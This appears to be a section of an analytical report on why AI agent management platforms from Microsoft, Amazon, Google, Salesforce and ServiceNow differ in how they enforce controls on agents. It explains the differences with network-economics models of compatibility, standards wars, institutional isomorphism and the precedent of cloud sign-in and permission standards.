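Most of the platforms fit this pattern. Microsoft's directory never receives the refund amount, Amazon's gateway does, and Salesforce's database also holds earlier refunds. Once Amazon began storing a session's earlier calls, it could offer rules about the order of calls. In Frontier's *Your AI Policy Can't Stop an Agent* (2026), a later comparison of 23 products, Hinchcliffe points out that a product may reliably block a tool call with little information about the business rule behind it. The *Agent Control Field Guide* from Geordie, which sells agent security, similarly describes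 usable controls on every platform it covers, but in different places.

Google is the exception. Its gateway can pass the body of a call to a customer's own software, but its ordinary access rules can't use the refund amount, though Google could presumably have written them to do so. The available information therefore limits which rules a vendor can offer, but the vendor still chooses how much of that information to use. The available information also doesn't explain why Microsoft put its check in a directory, whereas reuse does.

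### Customers who cannot easily leave

A company that has written hundreds of agent rules for one platform will hesitate to move to another. In *Four Paths to Compatibility*, Farrell and Simcoe (2011) observe that platform leaders with many existing customers prefer designs that keep switching hard, while newcomers try to make it easier. Vendors that want to keep switching hard will probably share the connections that make their products more useful but keep agent lists, policies and logs in their own formats.

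That is largely what has happened with MCP and A2A on one side and the vendors' registries on the other. Amazon may have a similar motive for blocking outside shopping agents. But Amazon also released Cedar as open source, and AgentCore accepts sign-ins from Microsoft's directory, steps that a company intent on locking in customers might not have taken.

The open-source licence makes leaving only a little easier, because the retailer would still have to rewrite the parts of each policy that name Amazon's gateway and tools.

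This motive is hard to tell from simple reuse of an existing directory, since both would lead Microsoft to manage agents through Entra. The difference should appear when a customer tries to leave. A vendor that reused its directory only to save work would have little reason to make it hard for the customer to export its agents' permissions and history in a format that a competitor could load.

Agents that learn could make it even harder to leave a vendor. In *Who Governs the Agents?*, Stanley considers support for agents that build memories from past work to be the most important feature of OpenAI's agent platform, Frontier (unrelated to the research firm). The retailer could rewrite a refund limit in an afternoon, but what its agent has learned from dealing with customers might not transfer at all.

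### Different risks and liabilities

If risk explains the differences, controls should vary by use, and vendors whose agents do the same work should have similar controls. The first prediction is correct. Utah requires physicians to approve an AI system's first prescriptions, but nobody requires similar approval for refunds. Walmart covers shoppers' losses from an agent's mistakes, while JPMorgan leaves its customers to bear those losses.

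Differences in risk often don't explain why vendors diverge. JPMorgan blocks outside agents and Wells Fargo allows them at the customer's risk, although both are protecting bank accounts. Microsoft, Amazon and Google all sell general-purpose platforms to largely the same companies, so differences in risk can't explain why one checks at a directory and the others at a gateway.

Reuse best explains where a vendor first put its check, and the information available there explains much of what the check can do. Risk mostly explains differences between industries. The gain from keeping customers better explains why the differences last, a problem economists have studied in other industries since the 1980s.

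### Why a large vendor may refuse a common format

Some products, such as telephones, are worth more when more people use them. Katz and Shapiro (1985), in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, modelled competition between companies that sell such products. In their model, a customer will pay up to

*r* + *v*(*y*)

where *r* is what the product is worth to that customer on its own, *y* is the number of users the customer expects in its network, and *v*(*y*) is the value the network adds. Each extra user adds value, but less than the user before.

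Suppose one vendor has 80 customers, another has 20, and a network adds the square root of its size to what a customer will pay. If the products are incompatible, each has its own network. The large vendor's network adds about 8.9 and the small vendor's about 4.5, so the large vendor can charge roughly 4.5 more. If the products become compatible, they share a network of 100, which adds 10 to each. The small vendor's product gains about 5.5 in value and the large vendor's only about 1.1, so the large vendor loses its entire price advantage.

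Katz and Shapiro conclude that companies with large networks or strong reputations tend to oppose compatibility, even when it would benefit society. Companies with small networks tend to favour it, sometimes even when it would leave society worse off.

In *High-Technology Industries and Market Structure*, Varian (2001) gives a simpler version, in which a company's value is its share of the market multiplied by the value of the whole market. The table below applies this to two invented agent platforms. With separate formats, the market is worth $100 million and the large vendor has 80% of it. A common format makes agents more useful and raises the total to $120 million, but it also makes switching easier, so the large vendor's share falls to 60%. The common format has no effect unless both vendors adopt it, and the figures ignore the cost of adopting it.

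| Value in $ millions | Small vendor keeps its own format | Small vendor adopts the common format |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Large vendor keeps its own format** | Large 80, small 20 | Large 80, small 20 |
| **Large vendor adopts the common format** | Large 80, small 20 | Large 72, small 48 |

The small vendor would gain $28 million from a common format, but the large one would lose $8 million, so it refuses. In principle, the small vendor could pay the large one $15 million to agree, and both would gain. The large vendor would also agree without payment if the format made the market valuable enough; with a 60% share, that vendor would break even at a market value of about $133 million.

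MCP probably passed that kind of test because it lets a vendor's agents use tools that many other companies have built, which adds a lot of value and gives customers little extra reason to leave. A shared language for refund rules would add less value and make it easier for customers to move their refund agents to a competitor. Farrell and Simcoe note that companies like to standardise the parts that complement their own technology and leave room to differ where they have an advantage.

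American carmakers once behaved in much the same way. According to Varian, small manufacturers wanted standard parts so they could compete with Ford and General Motors on cost. The two large companies showed no interest until the late 1920s, when they joined the effort, starting with products such as tyres and petroleum that other companies supplied.

*Choosing How to Compete* (Besen and Farrell, 1994) describes compatibility as a choice between competing to establish a standard and competing within a shared one. Companies may disagree about which kind of competition they prefer, and either can prevail. Agent vendors are doing both. They compete within a shared standard for calling tools and offer rival systems for controlling those calls.

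Vendors may or may not adopt Zenity's Agent Control Standard, which only defines how software requests and receives a policy decision. Montenegro considers whether this limited scope could help it spread as MCP did, but rejects the comparison because vendors would give up valuable control over whether a tool call proceeds. However, Google's gateway already lets a customer's own software make that decision. Google gives up some control to the customer, not to a competitor, so other large vendors might accept the same arrangement.

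### The contest to manage other vendors' agents

Hinchcliffe writes that Microsoft, Salesforce, ServiceNow, AWS and Google are all trying to become the control plane for a company's agents, including those that run elsewhere. Microsoft and ServiceNow have used tactics that Varian, drawing on Besen and Farrell, lists for standards wars, such as publicising market share and announcing products early. Microsoft advertises its 50 million registered agents, and ServiceNow promoted several kill switches when only one worked. Such publicity can help a vendor dominate the market. In Katz and Shapiro's model, customers who expect a seller to dominate will pay more for its product, and as a result it does dominate.

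Independent analysts have struggled to keep up with this contest. A Verdict article quoting Charlotte Dunlap of the research company GlobalData contrasted ServiceNow, whose control plane covers agents from any vendor, with companies such as Microsoft and Oracle that it said keep agent management inside their own products. But Microsoft doesn't fit that description, because its Agent 365 registry lists agents from Amazon, Google and Salesforce.

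In June 2026, Montenegro called Microsoft the most credible candidate to bring several vendors' agents together, but thought Salesforce's agents were unlikely to come under Microsoft's Entra. Five months later, Microsoft listed Salesforce among the platforms whose agents automatically receive Entra identities. Montenegro was wrong about identity but may still be right about control, because Microsoft says the capabilities vary by platform, and an agent doesn't need an Entra token to complete a refund inside Salesforce.

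Hinchcliffe, then at the same research firm as Montenegro, came closer. Hinchcliffe wrote that Microsoft seemed more interested in controlling the layer above other vendors' systems than in excluding those systems. (The firm, Futurum, discloses that it works for many technology companies.)

Microsoft's documentation shows how limited that control can be. To connect another platform, an administrator gives Agent 365 a credential for it. According to Microsoft, the Google credential lets Agent 365 list, read and delete agents, and the Amazon credential also lets it run them. Of these permissions, only deletion would stop a faulty refund agent, and none would let Agent 365 hold the $340 payment or change a Cedar policy.

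Farrell and Simcoe would call this connection a converter, which makes systems partly compatible while they remain different. Varian's example is AM and FM radio, which never reached a common standard but now coexist in one system. Converters suit a large vendor because its customers can manage agents from several platforms without the vendor changing its own format.

ServiceNow and Microsoft are also connecting their products in both directions. IDM's *ServiceNow Extends AI Governance into Microsoft 365* (2026) reports that ServiceNow's control plane can monitor agents in Agent 365, as a preview feature, and that ServiceNow will offer its own agents through Microsoft's marketplace. A retailer that bought both products might find its refund agent in two registries. If an administrator disabled the agent in one and a colleague restarted it from the other, the retailer would need a rule about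 which registry takes priority.

Smaller companies are competing too. In October, the vendor agnt8x (2026) counted 31 products in a new category that the research company Gartner calls AI agent management platforms. Quickenden (2026) reports in *Microsoft Leads Gartner Magic Quadrant for AI Agent Management* that Gartner defines these as managing agents "independent of the execution environment". Hinchcliffe warns buyers that seeing all their agents on one screen doesn't prove that the product applies one policy to them or can enforce it.

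Montenegro expects independent companies to be best at managing agents across platforms, because no large platform gains from managing its competitors' agents on neutral terms. Independent vendors also built the products companies needed to check the security settings of many online services at once, and larger platforms have since been absorbing them. Microsoft's connections to 11 other platforms suggest that independent companies may not have long to establish themselves in agent management.

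### Coercion, imitation and professional norms

Sociologists have another account of why organisations come to resemble each other. DiMaggio and Powell (1983), in *The iron cage revisited*, argue that organisations in the same field grow more alike under three kinds of pressure, even when this doesn't make them more efficient:

- **Coercion** comes from governments and from other organisations that they depend on.
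- **Imitation** means copying organisations that seem more successful or legitimate.
- **Professional norms** spread through shared training and through networks of people in the same line of work.

DiMaggio and Powell saw these pressures at WNET, a public television station in New York. Stanford GSB's *Unlocking the “Iron Cage” of Corporate Conformity* says that the station relied on government money, which the Reagan administration had cut, so it had to avoid upsetting its critics in Washington. Consultants were also advising it on how to cope. The 1983 paper proposed hypotheses but did not test them, so it is more useful for classifying evidence about agent platforms than for predicting what vendors will do.

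Utah's prescribing pilots are the clearest case of coercion. Doctronic, Legion Health and Nolla Health all follow the same three stages of physician review because the state's terms require it. General-purpose platforms face much less legal pressure. The EU has postponed its oversight requirements for high-risk systems, and Montenegro found no firm regulatory deadline for agent governance. Montenegro does think financial regulators could overcome commercial incentives by requiring different vendors' controls to work together.

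A company can also force those that depend on it to adopt a standard. OpenAI requires ChatGPT apps to use an MCP server, so developers who want to reach ChatGPT's users have little choice but to support MCP. No vendor has used similar power to make others adopt its approval rules.

It is harder to prove that vendors imitate one another. ServiceNow launched its AI Control Tower in May 2025, Microsoft announced Agent 365 as a "control plane" that November, and the data company Snowflake now promotes an "agentic control plane" in *The Agentic Control Plane*. Claude Code and Codex have both added a second model that can answer approval requests. These vendors may have copied one another or responded separately to the same customer complaints. Microsoft probably did not copy its control specification from Zenity's, because it appeared only six days later and the two differ so much.

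Vendors may also copy only the features that appear in product demonstrations. A competitor can easily see that Agent 365 has a registry and build one too. It is much harder for the competitor to see how another platform handles a $340 refund, and it has less commercial reason to match that behavior.

Professional norms have produced some shared advice. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) is a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded. The brief draws on discussions with security experts inside and outside the group. It treats agent security as a shared responsibility of developers, the companies that deploy agents and their users, each of whom has to make deliberate choices about an agent's authority. It also acknowledges that security can make agents harder to use. This advice and the guidance from the six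 cyber agencies give security staff at different companies similar checklists, but each company still decides on the $200 limit itself.

Montenegro expects governance programmes to multiply over the 18 months from June 2026, with mixed results. Auditors can easily count registered agents and check documents, but judging whether an agent has too much authority is harder. A retailer could register its refund agent, name a sponsor and pass an audit while letting the agent pay out $2,000 at a time. DiMaggio and Powell describe this kind of similarity, in which organisations adopt the same forms without necessarily working any better.

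### Buyers with several platforms

Companies that use several platforms have the most to gain from common controls. Microsoft gives the example of a business whose sales team builds agents on Salesforce, its data team on Databricks and its developers on Amazon. Hinchcliffe writes that chief information officers are increasingly rejecting closed AI systems in favour of ones that work together.

Gartner's figures suggest that the problem will grow. Quickenden reports Gartner's forecast that the average Fortune Global 500 company could have more than 150,000 agents by the end of 2028, up from fewer than 15 in 2025. Fewer than 13% of organisations believe they have the right governance for their agents. Gartner and Futurum sell advice on this market and Microsoft sells a remedy, so all three have a reason to stress the problem. The forecast of a 10,000-fold increase in three years deserves particular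 caution.

The 13% figure measures confidence, not whether buyers want a common standard. Low confidence could even encourage imitation, since DiMaggio and Powell connect uncertainty about technology with growing similarity. A buyer who doesn't know what good governance looks like may well choose the product that resembles its competitors.

Vendors can also satisfy much of this demand with converters. A company can see all its agents in one place by buying Agent 365 or ServiceNow's Control Tower, without Amazon and Salesforce having to agree on what a refund limit means. Buyers would have to ask for that agreement specifically. Farrell and Simcoe note that an influential customer can lead an industry to a standard, so a large bank that refused to buy any platform without portable approval records might do more to bring about a standard than a survey would.

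### The precedent of cloud access control

Companies faced a similar problem when they began using many online services. Employees had to sign in to each service, and each service needed rules about what they could do there. The industry settled on two standards for sign-in across companies, SAML and OpenID Connect, but each large cloud provider kept its own language for permissions.

The current version of SAML dates from 2005. Typically, an employee opens an online service, which sends the employee's browser to the company's identity provider. The identity provider confirms who the employee is and returns a signed statement. The service checks the signature and lets the employee in. OpenID Connect, completed in 2014, does much the same on top of OAuth.

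The signed statement can be short, perhaps an email address and a few group names. A service that accepts it is easier to sell, because the customer doesn't have to manage another set of passwords. The service also gives up little, since it still controls what each employee may do after signing in.

Montenegro attributes this success to sign-in having no competitive dimension and to compliance requirements that left companies no choice about SAML and OAuth. The first reason would make the second hardly necessary if it were right, but it is overstated. Microsoft and Okta compete to be a company's identity provider, while the services that accept sign-ins benefit from a standard whichever provider wins.

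Amazon, Google and Microsoft kept separate permission systems. The permission to read a stored file is `s3:GetObject` at Amazon, `storage.objects.get` at Google and `Microsoft.Storage/storageAccounts/blobServices/containers/blobs/read` at Microsoft. The rules are also structured differently. An Amazon policy typically lists the actions it allows or denies, while Microsoft and Google mostly assign people roles, which are bundles of permissions, for a particular part of the customer's account.

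A standard policy language, XACML, was already available. OASIS, an industry standards body, approved its first version in 2003. XACML could have expressed most of the refund rule. A policy could permit refunds up to $200 and deny those above $1,000. For amounts in between, it could return a permit with an "obligation", an instruction that the enforcement point must carry out before allowing the refund, such as getting a supervisor's approval.

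XACML standardised how to write a rule but not the terms in it. Two companies that used it still had to agree on what "refund amount" covered and what the approval obligation required. If Amazon and Google had both adopted XACML, a policy that mentioned `s3:GetObject` would still have had no effect at Google. XACML also used XML, a verbose text format, so even simple rules were long and awkward to write.

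The cloud providers also had little to gain from a common permission language. Amazon's storage permissions apply only to Amazon's storage, so most customers had no need to use the same rule at Google. A common language would have added little to the market's value in the payoff table, and each provider would have had to wait for a committee whenever a new product needed a new kind of rule.

Agent platforms are already repeating this pattern. The table lists the permissions Microsoft's registry requests on three other platforms to manage the agents there.

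| Platform | Listing agents | Deleting an agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon Bedrock | `bedrock:ListAgents` | `bedrock:DeleteAgent` |
| Google Vertex AI | `aiplatform.reasoningEngines.list` | `aiplatform.reasoningEngines.delete` |
| Salesforce Agentforce | Several broad scopes, including `api`, which covers managing user data | No separate permission listed |

Salesforce's permission differs most from the others. An administrator who only wants a list of agents has to grant a scope that covers managing user data, limited to what the chosen account can access.

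Agent permissions differ from cloud access permissions in some ways that make a common rule more likely. An agent on Amazon may call a tool on Salesforce and pay a customer through a third company, so a rule that worked everywhere would be much more useful than a shared storage permission. The terms are also easier to agree on because MCP already gives tool calls a common format and a $200 refund limit is the same amount on every platform, although vendors would still have to agree on whether it applies to each refund or to a total.

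Agent permissions are also harder to standardise than cloud permissions, which usually govern software whose steps a programmer wrote in advance. As Montenegro points out, a person may give an agent only a goal, and the agent works out the actions. If a manager tells an agent to "settle this complaint" and it refunds $340, a common rule language could check the amount, but there may be no record of whether the manager meant to authorise a refund. As with least privilege, the missing record matters less for a refund agent than for a general office assistant.

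Language models may also reduce the need for a common policy language. Amazon already uses a model to draft Cedar policies from plain English. The retailer could keep its refund rule in English, have a model translate it into each platform's language, and test each version with refunds of $200, $201, $1,000 and $1,001. Cloud customers didn't have this tool when XACML was new, so using a separate language for each provider took them more work than it would take the retailer now.
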